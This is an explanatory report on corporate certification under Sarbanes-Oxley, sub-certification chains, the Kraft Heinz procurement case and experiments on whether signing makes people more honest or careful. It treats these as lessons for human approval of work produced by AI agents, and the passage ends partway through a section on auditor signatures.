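# What personal certification regimes teach about human sign-off on AI-generated work

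## What a Sarbanes-Oxley certification says

A certification is a signed statement by a named person that a piece of work is accurate, or that its makers did it properly, with personal consequences if the statement is false. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of every public company to sign for the company's accounts each quarter and each year. Employees across many offices, rather than the two officers, prepare those accounts.

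AI agents are AI systems that use tools to carry out a task of many steps and deliver a finished result. They produce code, legal documents and analyses that a person then approves, and some rule-makers want that person to certify the work. Corporate certification has a record of more than twenty years, which may help show whether anyone checks more when a named person signs for work that others did. This section begins with the wording that corporate officers sign.

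### Why Congress asked for signatures

Enron, an energy trader, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts in partnerships left off its balance sheet. In June 2002 the telephone company WorldCom admitted to recording $3.8 billion of ordinary running costs as investments. Jeffrey Skilling, Enron's former chief executive, told Congress that he had been unaware of anything improper and was not an accountant. His counterpart at WorldCom, Bernard Ebbers, later gave a jury a similar account. Such claims are hard to rebut because fraud law covers knowing or reckless deception, and the head of a very large company may well not know how a subsidiary books its costs.

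The Act became law on July 30, 2002, and gave the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the securities markets, 30 days to put the officers' certification into effect. The SEC had proposed a certificate in mid-June, and later that month ordered the heads of the largest companies to swear to their latest accounts. The final rule, *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002), attributes investors' loss of confidence partly to their belief that senior officers paid too little attention to their companies' reports and the procedures behind them. The concern was inattention more than dishonesty. Officers who signed reports were already responsible for their contents, and the SEC wrote that the certificate created a new obligation without changing the standard of liability.

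### An invented company

The certificates contain a few accounting terms that a small example can explain. Suppose Larkfield Pumps, an invented publicly traded company, sells $150 million of water pumps a year through three regional offices. It counts a sale on the day the pump ships, so a clerk matches the invoice to a shipping slip before anyone records the sale. This matching is an internal control, a procedure a company uses to prevent or detect errors and fraud in its accounts.

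Now suppose that the sales manager in the Ohio office can record sales without a slip, though nobody has abused this yet. This may still be a material weakness, a flaw in internal controls serious enough that a significant error in the accounts could go undetected. The classification depends on how large an error could slip through, whether or not one has. If Ohio handles a third of all sales, the flaw is almost certainly a material weakness. If it sells only a few spare parts, the flaw may be a "significant deficiency", a lesser fault that still deserves the attention of the people who oversee the accounts, or it may not be worth reporting.

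Larkfield also has an outside auditor, an accounting firm that examines the yearly accounts and gives an opinion on them. The auditor cannot recheck every invoice. The SEC's *Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2003) recounts that auditors once tested transactions in detail and then moved to sampling, which made them depend on their clients' controls. If a control doesn't work, the auditor has to gather more evidence directly, which at Larkfield might mean pulling four hundred invoices instead of forty.

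In March, after Larkfield has published its yearly accounts, somebody discovers that Ohio recorded $12 million of pumps as sold in December, although they left the warehouse in January. Larkfield has to make a restatement, which is a correction of published accounts. Because the error is so large, it must issue new figures and tell investors to stop relying on the old ones. Accountants call this a "Big R" restatement. If the error had been $300,000, Larkfield could probably have made a "little r" restatement, correcting last year's column in its next report without reissuing the old accounts.

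### The Section 302 certification, clause by clause

Larkfield's chief executive and chief financial officer each sign the Section 302 certification with every quarterly and annual report. The SEC set the same text for all companies and barred any change of wording, even one that seems to make no difference. However, the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) lets a company that is not yet subject to the internal-control requirements leave out some of the language on them.

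First, the officer states that she has reviewed the report. The SEC described the burden of certifying as "reading and thinking critically" about each report. The GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2002), a review of the rule by Congress's audit office, gives the estimated burden as five hours and about $1,125 a report, or $68.6 million in all for some 20,000 companies. For the standard annual report, Form 10-K, the SEC expected certification to add 35,190 hours to the 12.3 million that companies already spent each year, an increase of only about 0.3 percent.

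The officer next certifies two things about accuracy, both based on her knowledge. The first is that the report contains no untrue statement of a material fact and leaves out nothing whose absence would make it misleading. The second is that the financial information fairly presents the company's condition and results. The SEC reads "fairly presents" as requiring more than compliance with generally accepted accounting principles, the standard American rules, so an officer who follows every accounting rule but still gives misleading financial information has certified falsely.

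The words "based on my knowledge," however, limit what the officer certifies. Taken alone, they would let an officer who knew nothing sign with a clear conscience, which is the Enron defense again. They also weaken the certificate in court. BCLP's *Is it time to take a fresh look at disclosure controls*, a law firm's note, describes a 2023 ruling involving the insurer AmTrust. A federal appeals court let investors pursue claims over the company's accounting for warranty revenue and deferred pay, but not over the officers' certificates. The judges classed the certificates as opinions, partly because of the knowledge wording, so it was not enough that they had turned out to be wrong. The investors would have needed facts showing that the officers had made no meaningful inquiry.

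The clause on controls matters most for checking, and it addresses the executive who pleads ignorance. In it, the officers accept responsibility for the company's controls and state that they have designed procedures to bring material information to them, evaluated whether those procedures work, and published their conclusions. An officer may truthfully say that she did not know about a problem, but she has also signed for the system meant to bring it to her attention. Carter Ledyard & Milburn's *SOX302 Certifications* (2020), a law firm's note, says the controls have to be sufficient to support the officers' belief that the report is accurate. The controls supply the reasonable basis for the signature, meaning the evidence a signer needs to certify honestly.

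These "disclosure controls" cover bookkeeping, but the SEC also wanted them to catch other material facts, such as a lawsuit or the loss of a large customer. In 2002 the evaluation had to fall within the 90 days before filing. In 2003 the SEC moved the evaluation date to the end of the period the report covers.

Finally, the officers state that they have told the auditors and the audit committee (the directors who oversee the accounts) about every significant deficiency and material weakness in the controls. They must also disclose to them any fraud, "whether or not material", by managers or by employees with a significant role in the controls. That includes a padded expense claim by Larkfield's head of accounting. This is the easiest part of the certificate for someone else to check, because the auditors know what the officers told them. The officers also report significant changes in the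 controls.

The SEC declined to prescribe how an officer should do all this. It recommended that companies set up a committee to decide what needs disclosing, and otherwise left each one to find a process that suited its business. Many adopted sub-certification, in which lower managers sign first for their own areas.

The penalties for a false Section 302 certification are civil. The SEC can act against the officer for breaching the reporting rules, and both the SEC and private investors can sue for securities fraud.

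### The criminal certificate and the yearly report on controls

Section 906 of the Act added a second, much shorter certificate, which the same two officers sign and which the SEC calls "separate and distinct" from the first. The officers state that the report fully complies with the reporting requirements of securities law and fairly presents the company's condition and results. The certificate required by the statute does not include the phrase "based on my knowledge", but the penalties depend on what the officer knew. An officer who certifies knowing that the report falls short faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to 10 years in prison. One who does so "willfully" faces up to $5 million and 20 years. The Act does not define "willfully", but courts in criminal cases commonly take it to mean that the person knew the conduct was unlawful. An officer who never looked, and so never knew,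 faces neither penalty unless prosecutors can prove that the officer deliberately avoided finding out.

For the first year, companies handled this certificate in different ways, and some sent it to the SEC as correspondence that investors couldn't see. After talks with the Justice Department, which prosecutes these cases, the SEC required companies to attach both certificates to their reports as exhibits.

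Section 404 requires management to state in each annual report that it is responsible for internal control over financial reporting, assess whether those controls were effective at year-end, and name the framework it used to judge them. Here too the company is reporting on itself, but the second half of the section, 404(b), requires an outside auditor to examine the controls and give an opinion on them as well as on the accounts. At Larkfield, the auditor checks whether Ohio can record a sale without a slip. If it can, the auditor will report a material weakness, whatever the officers concluded.

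### The rules in late 2026

In August 2026, officers still had to certify every quarterly and annual report under *Certification of disclosure in annual and quarterly reports* in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated edition of federal regulations. But two SEC proposals from May 2026 would change how often officers sign and who checks the controls they sign for.

A proposed SEC rule would make quarterly reports optional. Companies could replace their three quarterly reports with one half-year report and would still file an annual report, according to the law firm Fenwick's summary, *SEC Releases Proposed Semiannual Reporting Rule* (2026). Their officers would then certify twice a year instead of four times. According to another firm, SRFC, officers would still sign both the Section 302 and Section 906 certificates, and an accountant would review the half-year figures but not audit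 them.

The other proposal would narrow 404(b). Larkfield currently needs an auditor's opinion on its controls because outside investors hold $200 million of its shares and its revenue is above $100 million. Companies with less than $75 million in shares held by outside investors are exempt, as are many with low revenue and most that went public within the past five years. The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) would limit the requirement to companies that have been public for five years and have at least $2 billion in shares held by outside investors. More than half of companies already go without the auditor's opinion on controls, and the proposal would raise the share to about 81 percent. Those companies are small and together account for 6.5 percent of the market's publicly held value. Their management would still report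 on controls, and auditors would still examine their accounts.

The SEC argues that the cost of the outside auditor's opinion burdens small companies most and helps keep them off the public markets. It also concedes that the auditor's work may uncover a material weakness that management missed or played down. Georgiev (2026), a law professor who supports simpler categories, objects that Congress meant lighter rules for new companies to be a temporary on-ramp, and that the proposal would make them the permanent default.

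Neither proposal had become law by late 2026. The SEC's page on the first, *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), listed it as a proposed rule. In late October, *A one-person quorum* (Behar, 2026), a commentary hostile to the agency, still described twice-yearly reporting as a plan. If the 404(b) change takes effect, Larkfield's officers will continue to certify that they have evaluated their controls, but no outsider will have to give an opinion on whether those controls work.

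### Diligent and ritual sign-off

If Larkfield's December sales happen to be in order, the chief executive's certificate has the same wording regardless of what she did before signing it. She might have asked for the results of the invoice tests, seen that Ohio failed, and held the report back until her staff had traced every December sale. Or she might have signed on Thursday because the report was due on Friday.

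The first is a diligent sign-off, which depends on a check that could have led the signer to refuse. The second is a ritual sign-off, which she would have given whatever the work contained. The test is what would have happened if the accounts had been wrong. The accuracy of the accounts does not settle this, because a ritual signer may be given good accounts and a diligent one may miss a clever fraud. Hours of reading do not make a sign-off diligent if nothing in the report could have led her to refuse. The chief executive does not have to inspect invoices herself. She can rely on the clerk and the finance staff, provided that bad news from Ohio can reach her and would stop her from signing.

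Nobody can directly observe whether an officer checked anything before signing. The certificates use fixed wording, so they don't show what work was behind them. Counting refusals is a poor substitute, because an officer who makes her staff fix faulty records before the deadline still signs, and outsiders never learn that she might have refused. Evidence of real checking therefore has to come from weaknesses that companies disclose before an error surfaces, experiments in which researchers vary who signs, and the emails and testimony that come out when a certificate proves false.

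## How sub-certifications pass up a company

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires only the two officers' signatures, and companies added sub-certifications themselves. Lynn (2022), who once worked at the SEC, notes in *One More Anniversary* that the agency has given no substantive guidance on using them. According to Carter Ledyard & Milburn, the Section 302 rules do not apply to the lower managers who sign sub-certifications, though other securities laws can.

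Sub-certification spread early. PLANSPONSOR's *Companies Asking Financial Professionals to 'Subcertify' Financial Data* (2003) reports a survey in which about a third of corporate finance staff, from treasurers to cash managers, said their employers wanted them to sub-certify figures. EY's *Optimizing your sub-certification process for resilience and disruption* (2026) reports that 92 percent of 102 surveyed companies had a formal process by late 2025. EY, an accounting firm, ran that survey with the Society for Corporate Governance, an association of company secretaries and in-house lawyers. Companies that join such a body may care more than most about procedure, so the share among all companies could be lower.

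### One quarter, step by step

Larkfield Pumps closes its books for the first quarter on March 31. Early in April its controller, who runs the bookkeeping, sends a questionnaire to fifteen managers and gives them a week to answer. This arrangement is typical. In EY's survey, the controller or chief accounting officer ran the process at 57 percent of companies, and 79 percent sent out the forms after the period ended. Companies most often had 11 to 20 signers, but a quarter had 51 or more.

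Most signers are senior. Nearly all companies ask finance and accounting staff to sign (96 percent), and most ask the legal department (83 percent) and the heads of business units (81 percent). Few ask sales staff (18 percent), regional leaders (15 percent) or manager-level employees (9 percent). Larkfield's list would therefore probably leave out the Ohio sales manager, who knows best that Ohio can record a sale without a shipping slip. The employee responsible for matching invoices to slips is more likely to be on it, because half of companies ask such "control owners" to sign.

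Sub-certifications consist mostly of general assurances. At 85 percent of companies, signers acknowledge that they have complied with the internal controls in their own area, and at 82 percent, with the relevant rules. Fewer companies ask questions that might bring out a particular fact: 58 percent ask about events since the quarter ended, 49 percent about undisclosed problems with suppliers, customers or partners, and only 3 percent about whether the signer used AI to produce the information.

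About two-thirds of companies send everyone the same questions. Morrison (2018), in *Benchmarking*, summarized an earlier survey of about 100 companies, in which just over 48 percent used a single version. The surveys had different respondents, so the increase may not be a real trend, but it gives no sign that companies are tailoring their forms more. Morrison also found that some signers certify the entire report and others only their own part.

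Suppose Larkfield's national head of sales has heard about Ohio. She can report it as an exception on her form, which goes back to the controller's office, usually through software. Finance or accounting staff most often decide whether such a concern matters, sometimes with the lawyers, so the department that prepared the accounts also judges complaints about them. About a third of companies have no formal process for looking into concerns.

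A manager who doesn't want to sign may let the deadline pass. Nearly three-quarters of companies respond to a late form with an informal reminder, while 14 percent automatically refer it to the next level of management. Lynn suggests that companies ask whether they have a plan for when a manager refuses to sign.

Exceptions seem to be rare. Many of EY's respondents said the process had rarely or never turned up a concern worth pursuing, though one added that it could still prompt conversations and changes to the draft report. Managers may be fixing problems before the form arrives, or they may be signing without looking. The survey doesn't show which, because it measured how often companies found concerns and couldn't count the errors they missed.

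Sub-certification answers should go next to the disclosure committee that the SEC recommended each company set up. Morrison (2020), in *SOX Disclosure Committee Practices*, reports that 96 percent of surveyed public companies had one or something similar. Its members nearly always include the controller or chief accounting officer, the top lawyer, the corporate secretary and the head of investor relations. Yet 44 percent of the companies in EY's survey run sub-certification separately from the committee, and only 38 percent give the committee a summary or the detailed answers. Some companies do not require the answers before the committee meets. The audit committee receives some report of the results at 62 percent of companies, often just the anomalies.

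Finally the results reach the chief executive. BCLP recommends that both officers read the report, then meet with the disclosure committee and the audit committee to discuss what went wrong during the quarter and how the staff resolved it. At Larkfield the chief executive might instead get one line, "fifteen of fifteen received, no exceptions." The line would read the same even if the controller had decided in April that Ohio was a small matter.

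### Arguments for and against the chain

The main argument for sub-certification is that it puts responsibility on the people who know how each office books its sales. FindLaw's *Please Sign Here*, a guide for companies, accepts that the size and complexity of a business may make sub-certification necessary in practice, and adds that it can strengthen a culture of accurate reporting. But the argument depends on who signs, and the typical list of signers stops well above the Ohio sales office.

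Lynn's second reason is that sub-certifications help protect the executive legally. In a Section 906 case, prosecutors will find it harder to prove that she knew a report was false if her managers told her in writing that it was sound, and harder still if they were specific. But a form that a manager signed in two minutes may protect her nearly as well as one that took two days, as long as she had no reason to doubt it. Companies therefore have a motive to collect signatures even if doing so never catches an error.

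Critics object that the chain undoes what Congress intended. The Act was supposed to hold two officers responsible, and FindLaw warns that with sub-certifications the buck may stop somewhere else, or that "no one knows where it stops." Lynn reports a similar complaint, that the two officers use the forms to pass responsibility to their subordinates. Both insist that sub-certifications cannot replace the officers' own diligence. On the First Reference blog, a writer who has published a guide to Section 404 says that in the past most chief executives and chief financial officers signed without rigorously examining their controls.

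An article in FEI Daily, a publication for finance executives, argues that inconsistent sub-certifications and informal handovers put the most pressure on a company just before the filing deadline, when it has the least time to fix anything. Most companies make this worse by sending out the sub-certification forms after the quarter has closed.

The usual advice is to make the forms specific. BCLP recommends tailoring each one to the signer's role rather than copying the officers' certificate, and FindLaw suggests that signers affirm facts instead of general conclusions. Specific facts give a signer grounds to refuse. A manager can sign "I have complied with applicable controls" without thinking of any particular control. If the form reads "Ohio recorded no sale in March without a shipping slip," she can check the records, and if the statement is false, she must either say so or knowingly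 sign something untrue.

In the 2003 survey, nearly 80 percent of people asked to sub-certify were highly or moderately concerned about their own liability, and 23 percent sought a lawyer's advice. Researchers have since run experiments on whether such worry leads to more checking.

### Sixty signers who are each right 99 percent of the time

Even careful signers make mistakes, and a long chain contains many chances for one. Take a larger company than Larkfield, with 60 sub-certifiers. Suppose that each one's statement is accurate 99 percent of the time, and that their mistakes are independent, meaning that one person's mistake makes nobody else's more likely. The chance that all 60 are right in a given quarter is 0.99 multiplied by itself 60 times:

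0.99^60 ≈ 0.55

So in about 45 percent of quarters, at least one sub-certification is wrong. The chance of a full year with none wrong is about 9 percent. For a 95 percent chance of a quarter with none wrong, each signer would have to be wrong less than once in a thousand times.

The risk is smaller than it sounds, because on average only 0.6 of the 60 statements would be wrong each quarter, and most such errors would be too small to affect the accounts materially. Independent errors also tend to offset each other, as when one office overstates its costs and another understates them. If two people separately check the same contract, both will miss a problem only once in 10,000 times.

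These reassurances depend on the signers' errors being independent, which they aren't when everyone is under the same pressure. Suppose the 60 signers make no errors in nine quarters out of ten. In the tenth, the company is about to miss a target that determines everyone's bonus, and each signer has a 10 percent chance of signing something false. The average signer is still right 99 percent of the time, and the share of quarters with no false certifications rises from 55 percent to 90 percent.

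But in the bad quarter about six sub-certifications are false at once, and all of them probably err in the direction that helps the company meet its target. If the signers erred independently, six or more errors would occur in only about one quarter in 32,000. The second check also loses most of its value, because in the bad quarter two people looking at the same contract both get it wrong once in 100 times instead of once in 10,000, even if they do not talk to each other. The chief executive, who has seen a long run of clean forms, has no particular reason to doubt this set.

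### Kraft Heinz

The food companies Kraft and Heinz merged in July 2015 and promised investors large cost savings. The combined company set savings targets for its purchasing staff and tied bonuses to them. In a complaint against Klaus Hofmann, the chief procurement officer, the SEC (2021) alleges that from late 2015 to the end of 2018 purchasing staff disguised deals with suppliers to meet these targets.

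If a supplier pays a customer $3 million up front in return for a three-year contract, the customer has to spread the saving over the three years. If the payment is a rebate on this year's purchases, the customer can count all of it this year. According to the SEC, purchasing staff got around this accounting rule by negotiating contracts that described payments for future business as rebates on past or current purchases. In other deals, the supplier could take the money back later, or cut its prices for a few months and then raise them, and the company's controllers did not get the full terms.

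The SEC says that Hofmann had plenty of warning. In 2014 he signed a letter under which a packaging supplier would pay Heinz $3.5 million if the two agreed to a new three-year contract. According to a later planning document, without the right wording Heinz could "book only 1/3 of benefit" in 2015. Hofmann approved a final contract that called the money a payment for 2015 purchases, and the company counted it all in that year. In 2017 a sugar supplier paid $2 million, which Kraft Heinz was to return through higher sugar prices over three years, so the deal saved nothing. Hofmann took part in monthly reviews which disclosed that the payment depended on a contract extension, but the company still recorded the full $2 million as a saving that August.

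The timing fits the model of shared pressure. Purchasing beat its savings target in 2016, and the SEC found less misconduct that year. By 2017 the easy savings from the merger had run out and ingredient prices were rising, but Hofmann and a more senior executive did not adjust the targets. Of the roughly 59 transactions in the alleged scheme, 54 took place in 2017 and 2018, across several regions.

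In 2018, a supplier offered a price cut and other benefits worth $11.5 million in return for a five-year contract to buy new grades of cardboard. The supplier would have the right to take back some of the benefits. One of Hofmann's subordinates told him there could be a gain that year "if we get the wording correct." The SEC alleges that Hofmann discussed the wording with the supplier's chief executive and approved a contract that left out the link between the benefits and future obligations, although he understood that the controllers would rely on the contract.

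Hofmann then signed a sub-certification that the purchasing division's financial statements for the first three quarters of 2018 were accurate and complete. Kraft Heinz used such forms to confirm that it had properly recorded all material transactions and agreements. It relied on Hofmann's form when it prepared its own assurances to its outside auditors.

The chief operating officer, Eduardo Pelleissone, who sat on the disclosure committee, also signed. The SEC's order, which Posner quotes in *SEC Charges Kraft Heinz with Improper Expense Management Scheme*, found that Pelleissone failed to review the quarterly and annual filings he received but still certified that he knew of no inaccuracies in them. If so, this was a ritual sign-off, because nothing in a filing he had not reviewed could have led him to refuse.

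The sub-certifications did not expose any of this. Kraft Heinz's *Form 8-K* (2019), a notice to investors, says that the company began its investigation after the SEC sent it a subpoena in October 2018. The company first announced a correction of $25 million, then raised it to $208 million over 295 transactions. The misstatements affected twelve annual and quarterly reports. BDO's *Fraud deconstructed* (2023) recounts that, in its next annual report, the company acknowledged material weaknesses in its controls and said that employees had circumvented them and withheld information to meet financial targets.

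The alleged scheme accounts for only about $50 million of the $208 million. The company found many of the other errors when it reviewed its supplier contracts, and said they might or might not have resulted from misconduct. Some were probably ordinary misreadings of complicated agreements. Those errors also got through the sub-certifications, which suggests that the chain had problems besides dishonest paperwork.

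The sums were small for a company of this size. Kraft Heinz estimated that the corrections would change its adjusted EBITDA, the earnings measure it gave investors, by less than 2 percent in any year. Kraft Heinz (2021) later put the effect of the 59 transactions at no more than 1 percent in any reporting period. The company withdrew the old accounts, a "Big R" restatement, because the misconduct had lasted for years and involved many transactions, suppliers and employees. The small sums give the signers a partial defense. Their forms covered "material" transactions, and a manager could tell himself that a $2 million sugar deal was not material to a company with adjusted EBITDA of more than $7 billion a year, but sixty managers could each make the same excuse.

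The SEC (2021) announced the settlements in September of that year. Kraft Heinz paid $62 million. Pelleissone paid a $300,000 penalty and gave up about $14,000 in gains and interest. Hofmann agreed to pay $100,000 and accepted a five-year ban on serving as an officer or director of a public company. All three settled without admitting or denying the SEC's claims. Kraft Heinz has said its own investigation found no misconduct by senior management.

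The SEC charged the two executives under fraud provisions that require only negligence, a failure to take reasonable care, and did not accuse them of deliberate fraud. Its complaint says that Hofmann "negligently approved" the contracts and should have known that they were misleading. The complaint is harsher on the purchasing staff, who it says manipulated deals to record savings early. The SEC named neither the chief executive nor the chief financial officer in the case, although their Section 302 certifications were at the top of the chain.

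### Which link could have stopped it?

Hofmann was the best informed of the signers, but he had already approved the contracts, so an honest exception on his form would have contradicted his own decision. His bonus depended most on the savings his division got from suppliers, and Pelleissone's also depended on cutting costs. There were too few lawyers to review purchasing contracts, and the company tied their pay to helping the division reduce costs. A disguised contract had to get past several people, but all of them were rewarded for cutting the same costs. Another signature from that group would probably have changed little.

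The disclosure committee might have caught something if Pelleissone had read the filings. But the filings showed only totals, so a $2 million rebate would not have been visible. His knowledge of the deals came from internal presentations, and he would have had to connect it to those totals.

The controllers had the best chance of catching mistimed savings, because their job was to decide when the company could count them. The check sometimes worked. Before the merger, Heinz's purchasing staff tried to count a $10 million payment from a potato supplier all at once, but the company ended up correctly spreading it over the contract. In 2017 the controllers correctly decided to spread another rebate over a future year. According to the SEC's order, they then gave in to pressure and let the company count all of it in 2017 without adequate documents.

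For most of the disguised deals, the controllers had only the contract, whose wording the purchasing staff had changed. But the real terms of the sugar deal came up in the division's monthly performance reviews. A controller who attended those reviews, and whose manager would back a refusal, could have stopped the $2 million in August 2017 without anyone signing another form.

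## Whether putting a name on work makes people more careful

If the SEC is right about Kraft Heinz, signing could have stopped Hofmann only if it made him more candid about contracts he had approved himself, and it could have stopped Pelleissone only if it made him read the filings.

Researchers have tested candor more often than effort, probably because experiments are easier to build when people can lie about something they already know. But effort matters at least as much when people sign for others' work, because they cannot disclose errors they never found.

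### Sub-certification and effort

In an experiment reported in *Subcertification and Relationship Quality*, Vance (2010) directly compared how hard subordinates worked on an accounting estimate that had to be accurate. Larkfield needs such estimates every quarter, for example of how many pumps customers will return under warranty. A manager can produce that number in ten minutes or spend a day with the repair records.

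Vance required only some subordinates to sub-certify, and compared subordinates on good terms with their manager to those on poor terms. The comparison comes from leader-member exchange theory, which holds that a manager has a different relationship with each subordinate, some based on trust and mutual favors and others on little more than the job description.

Subordinates on good terms with their manager worked harder on the estimate than those on poor terms. But among those on good terms, the ones who had to sub-certify put in less effort than the ones who did not. A seminar abstract of the same study, also titled *Subcertification and Relationship Quality*, adds that subordinates on poor terms put in more effort when they had to sign. The journal's abstract mentions only the decrease, so the evidence for the increase is weaker.

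One possible explanation is that the form changes how people see the task. An employee who checks the repair records because she doesn't want to let her manager down may take the form as distrust and then do only what it requires. But the form also gives an employee who never cared about the manager's opinion a reason to look at the records.

The overall effect in a company would then depend on who signs. Most sub-certifiers are senior, and people who work closely with the chief executive are probably on better terms with her than the average employee. If so, companies may be collecting signatures from the people most likely to become less careful after signing.

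Ang and Cheng (2016) studied people who had to make more than one decision. Signing made people less likely to make a self-serving first decision, but it made those who did more likely to stick with it in the second. When an audit was possible, signing had no benefit.

The second decision matters because sub-certifiers usually sign every quarter. If Larkfield's Ohio manager signs for padded sales in March, an honest form in June would show that the March form was false. The result on audits raises doubts about what certification adds under Sarbanes-Oxley, since every company whose officers certify its annual accounts also has an outside auditor. People who expect an audit may already be as careful as a signature would make them. But auditors work from samples, so a signature might still affect a purchasing manager who expects nobody to look at a particular rebate.

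### Employees who know about a fraud

An employee who sees a fraud often works for the person who committed it. In *An Examination of Financial Sub-certification and Timing of Fraud Discovery*, Lowe, Pope and Samuels (2015) asked whether a superior's signature makes the employee less willing to speak up.

In their experiment, a subordinate knows that a superior has committed fraud. The researchers varied whether the superior had signed a sub-certification that there was no fraud or the company had no such form. They also varied whether the fraud came to light before or after the company filed its reports with the SEC. Each participant saw only one of the four combinations.

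Lowe and colleagues expected participants to feel less personal responsibility if the superior had signed, and so to be less willing to report. They also expected participants to think that managers would be less responsive once the reports had gone to the SEC, which would reduce reporting too.

In line with the first prediction, participants felt less responsible and were less inclined to report the fraud when the superior had sub-certified. A further analysis suggested that feeling less responsible explained part, but not all, of their reduced willingness to report it. Contrary to the second prediction, timing affected neither what participants expected of managers nor what they intended to do.

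Participants seem to have taken the signature to mean that the problem was the superior's responsibility, not theirs. At Larkfield, a clerk who sees the Ohio manager record a sale without a shipping slip might reason that the manager signed the figures and will have to answer for them. One might have expected the signature to encourage reporting, because a superior who lies on a signed form has done something worse and given the employee one more thing to report.

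The experiment could not test a possible benefit of sub-certification, deterring fraud, because the superior had already committed the fraud in every version. Lowe and colleagues could measure only how the form harms a company afterwards. They also asked what participants intended to do, and people may act differently when their own jobs are at risk. Given these limits, they advised audit committees only to weigh the drawbacks of sub-certification as well as its benefits.

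### Signing at the top of the form

The best-known claim about signatures was that people would be more honest if they signed a form before filling it in. Most forms ask for a signature at the end, when the person has already decided whether to lie. *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient and Decreases Dishonest Self-reports* (Shu, Mazar and colleagues, 2012) argued that signing first would bring ethics to mind when it could still make a difference.

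They reported three experiments. In the first, 101 students solved number puzzles for money and then reported their earnings and travel expenses on a mock tax form. The students didn't know that the researchers could tell how many puzzles each of them had solved. One group signed a statement at the top of the form, another signed it at the bottom, and a third had no statement to sign. The wording resembled that of a corporate certificate. Signers declared that they had examined the return and that "to the best of my knowledge and belief it is correct ...".

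Students who signed at the top of a form overstated their performance much less than those who signed at the bottom. The gap was about 1.05 standard deviations, a very large effect for such a small change. (A standard deviation measures how much results typically vary from person to person.) In a second experiment with 60 students, the gap was 0.53 standard deviations.

In the third experiment, 13,488 customers of a car insurance company reported their odometer readings. Those who signed at the top appeared to have driven about 2,400 more miles than those who signed at the bottom. Higher mileage can raise a premium, so the researchers took the larger figures as a sign of more honest reporting.

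Governments in several countries tried to use the idea. Then three researchers, one of whom had co-written the 2012 paper, began a project on online honesty and could not reproduce the effect. The 2012 paper's other authors joined them to directly repeat the first experiment. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reported six new studies with 5,794 participants in total.

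In one of these studies, people rolled a twelve-sided die twice, reported the sum, and received more lottery tickets for reporting higher sums. Honest reports would average 13. Those who signed first reported 14.76 on average and those who signed last reported 14.48, so both groups cheated a little and signing first did not help. Four more studies used word puzzles, some of them unsolvable, so anyone who claimed to have solved them all was lying. Across the five studies, the difference between signing first and signing last was never more than 0.11 standard deviations, and neither order had an overall advantage.

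The direct repeat had 1,235 participants, enough for a good chance of detecting an effect a tenth the size of the original. Of those who signed at the bottom, 56 percent cheated, so there was plenty of dishonesty to reduce, but signing at the top changed neither the share who cheated nor the amount they claimed. According to Many Co-Authors' *Living #24*, a statement by six of the seven authors, Kristal collected the data for all six studies. She had no part in the 2012 paper. The authors later asked the journal to correct some reporting errors in the new paper.

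While preparing the 2020 paper, the researchers noticed that customers in the old insurance data who signed at the top had driven about 15,000 fewer miles than the others before the experiment began. A random split of so many people should have produced nearly equal groups, so they suspected that the randomization had failed, and they posted the data.

Anonymous researchers downloaded the file and found more serious problems. They published their evidence in 2021 with Data Colada, a blog that checks published research for errors and fraud. The file showed as many cars driven 40,000 miles as 10,000 or 500, and none driven more than 50,000, whereas real mileage clusters around a typical figure. Customers had rounded many of their earlier readings to the nearest hundred or thousand, but the new readings showed no sign of rounding. Among the earlier readings for customers' first cars, half were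 in a different typeface and seemed to be copies of the other half with a random number added.

Data Colada concluded that someone had fabricated the data but could not tell from the file who had done it. The journal retracted the 2012 paper that year. The replication register kept by FORRT, a network that promotes reproducible research, lists only the 2020 attempt for this paper.

The retraction leaves open whether signing is better than not signing, and Kristal and colleagues say they do not have enough evidence to tell. Two experiments, one of them from the retracted paper, found no difference between people who signed at the bottom and people who signed nothing. In a third, which the original authors never published, people who signed first were more honest than people who saw no statement.

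Trials with real tax forms are no clearer. Moving the signature made no difference in a British local authority, and an extra signature prompt did not raise tax collection in Guatemala. In the United States, vendors who saw an added prompt at the start of a form declared higher sales, but the published account gives few statistical details.

None of these experiments could show whether signing makes people check, because the participants had little to check. The students knew how many puzzles they had solved, and a driver can read an odometer in seconds. A chief executive who signs for the work of fifteen departments has to find out whether the accounts are right before she can truthfully certify them.

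### Naming auditors

Auditors are a better test, because their job is to check accounts that other people prepared. A partner at the audit firm, called the engagement partner, leads each audit and answers for it. In many countries she signs the audit report in her own name, but in the United States she signs the firm's name.

Blay, Gooden and colleagues, in *The Effect of an Auditor Identity Disclosure Requirement on Audit Quality*, compared the two practices in a simulated audit market. Participants misreported less when their identities were disclosed than when they stayed anonymous, and even less when they also had to sign. But the effect came from participants who had scored high on a questionnaire about sensitivity to social norms. If that holds outside the laboratory, a signature mostly improves reporting by people who already care what others think of them. The experiment also measured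 false reporting, which again is a matter of candor.

Rule changes in two countries provide larger tests. The British Companies Act required engagement partners to sign audit reports in their own names for financial years ending in April 2009 or later. *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) compared audits just before and after the change.

Nobody can observe the quality of an audit directly, so the researchers used several indirect measures, including "abnormal accruals". An accrual is income or a cost recorded before any cash moves, such as Larkfield's allowance for warranty claims. Managers can use accruals to move profit from one year to another because the amounts depend on judgment. Researchers predict from a company's business how large its accruals should be, and treat any difference from that prediction as a possible sign of manipulation.

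In the first year of the British rule, abnormal accruals fell, reported earnings became more informative, and fewer companies reached an earnings threshold that managers are often suspected of straining to meet. Auditors also issued more qualified reports, in which they withhold full approval of the accounts. Qualified reports are the most relevant measure for diligent sign-off because they are partial refusals, but they can also increase because the accounts got worse. Audit fees rose too, perhaps because auditors worked more hours or charged for the added personal risk.

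The rule took effect during a recession, when auditors may have been more cautious anyway, so Carcello and Li also compared British companies with similar ones in the United States and elsewhere in Europe. They found the results "generally consistent" with better audits in Britain.

### The American compromise

In 2009 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US public companies, suggested that American partners sign too. It argued that signing would make them feel more accountable, and compared the idea to the Sarbanes-Oxley certificates.

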